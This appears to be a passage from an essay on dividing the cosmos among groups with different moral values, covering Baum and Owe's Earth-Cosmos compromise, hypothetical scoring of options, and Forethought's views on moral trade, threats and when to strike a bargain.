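In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) apply compromise to the whole accessible universe. They imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do its own moral reasoning, and ask what people should wish for. People who want as much value as possible might have to wish for humanity to be replaced, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible arrangement of matter. Others would find it monstrous to wish for the deaths of everyone they love. Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearranging everything else to produce as much value as possible.

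Neither side would give up much. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, and the universe contains at least 100 billion galaxies. Only a small part of the universe may be within reach, but people could set aside the whole solar system, and perhaps the whole Milky Way, and still leave most of the reachable part for other uses. Life on Earth has done very little outside the solar system except send out five probes. Baum and Owe add that a compromise could prevent a war over the question, and that preserving Earth would protect against a badly worded wish. If someone asked for happiness and the genie filled the galaxies with smiley faces, people would still have Earth.

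People who want the most value can object that rearranging Earth too would produce more of it. Some environmental philosophers could object for the opposite reason, because they value natural processes even on lifeless planets and would leave the rest of the cosmos alone too. Baum and Owe call the case for their plan strong but not definitive. They leave open where to draw the boundary, what to maximise beyond it, and what to do on Earth. The question of what to do on Earth includes the dispute between B and D over the valley, which no amount of space elsewhere would settle.

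Suppose A scores the split at 9.9, because A gives up only one small planet, and B scores it at 8.5, because B keeps the valley but may lose some of its young people to space. C gives it 3, the same as F1, because nearly all the suffering that worries C would happen far from Earth. The total is 21.4, above F3's 19, so the split wins if we add the scores with equal weights. A majority also accepts it if the pass mark is 5. But C rules it out in Nash bargaining with extinction as the fallback.

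### Why a share of space doesn't satisfy C

Baum and Owe also consider dividing the rest of the cosmos into segments and maximising a different value in each. A and a rival that prized biodiversity could each have a segment. C could have an empty one, but suffering in the other segments would still be objectionable under C.

Suppose C's score for the split rises in a straight line from 3, if settlers use everything beyond Earth, to 7, its score for F2, if they use nothing. C's score would be 4.3 with a third of the cosmos empty, and would not match its score for extinction until half was empty. If A's score falls in a straight line from 10 to 2 over the same range, A would score the half-empty split at 6, the same as F3.

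C would do better to bargain over how A uses its share. Forethought points out that two groups can sometimes both get most of what they want from the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society with plenty of both. Suppose A's settlers adopted safeguards that prevented 90 per cent of the suffering beyond Earth but left A with only nine-tenths of what it hoped to gain there. On the same linear scales, A would score the result at about 9.2 and C at 6.6, and B could still have 8.5. All three would prefer this to F3. But C would have to trust the safeguards in places it could never inspect, and members of C who think no benefit can make up for extreme suffering would still object to the remaining 10 per cent.

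Forethought expects the gains from trade to be largest when groups want different things. One group might care most about our own solar system and another about distant galaxies, or one might want its benefits soon while the other will wait. In an example much like the Earth-Cosmos plan, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies they can reach. Groups that look similar may have less to trade. Two people who want the universe devoted to worshipping different gods can't use the same temples, but either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Trade is also harder between groups that are never satisfied with their share.

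Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. It is more hopeful about a future in which some people do and then trade with the rest. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from below 1 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*.

### Threats and timing

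People who can bargain can also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Even if he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. C is especially vulnerable to extortion by anyone who can cause suffering with few resources. If bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, threats that people carry out could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small share of its resources. Forethought has not studied threats in depth, and notes that publishing research on them may encourage people to make them. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice, but is unsure whether every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or whether such a system would last.

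Ordinary politics could also prevent a good division. If only a few people hold power, fewer moral views will have anyone to bargain for them. If a majority can ban whatever it doesn't value, B and C could forbid settlement beyond Earth, even though A would give up a great deal for it.

The timing of the bargain also matters, because power and fallbacks change. Today A can't reach other stars without help from B and C. It needs taxes, launch sites and peace, and they can ask for something in return. Once A has ships that can support themselves, its fallback is F1 and it no longer needs their consent. B and C therefore have reason to settle the terms early, while A has reason to wait unless it fears that war or extinction will come first.

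An early bargain would protect B and C only if A still had to keep it after becoming stronger. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break. Such a contract would protect B, but it would also bind people who never agreed to it. If A and B signed one next year, it could assign the valley to B permanently, and D's great-grandchildren would be unable to renegotiate.
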